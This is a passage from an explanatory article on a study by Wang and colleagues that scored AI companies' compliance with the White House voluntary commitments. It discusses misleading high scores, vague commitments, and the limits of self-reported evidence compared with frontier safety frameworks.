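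High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either. The researchers counted those companies as having met the commitment, which gave them credit for precautions they had no need to take. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%.

The vaguest commitments were the easiest to satisfy. For example, companies had promised to protect children without saying how, and Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether commitments this general mean anything.

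The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Early signatories scored 69% and later ones 45%, but the researchers think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start. King and Lenox could at least compare members with non-members, and had data from before the programme began.

Frontier frameworks are easier to check in some respects. For example, anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time. But as with the White House commitments, a reader still has to rely on the company's own account of most of what it does about security. The 16 companies that made the White House commitments signed nearly the same text, so one set of questions worked for all of them. With the frameworks, a researcher would have to write a separate set for each company, and the questions would be easiest for the company that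 had promised least.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. They also recommend tailoring commitments to the type of company that signs them. Companies that write their own frameworks can already do all of this.
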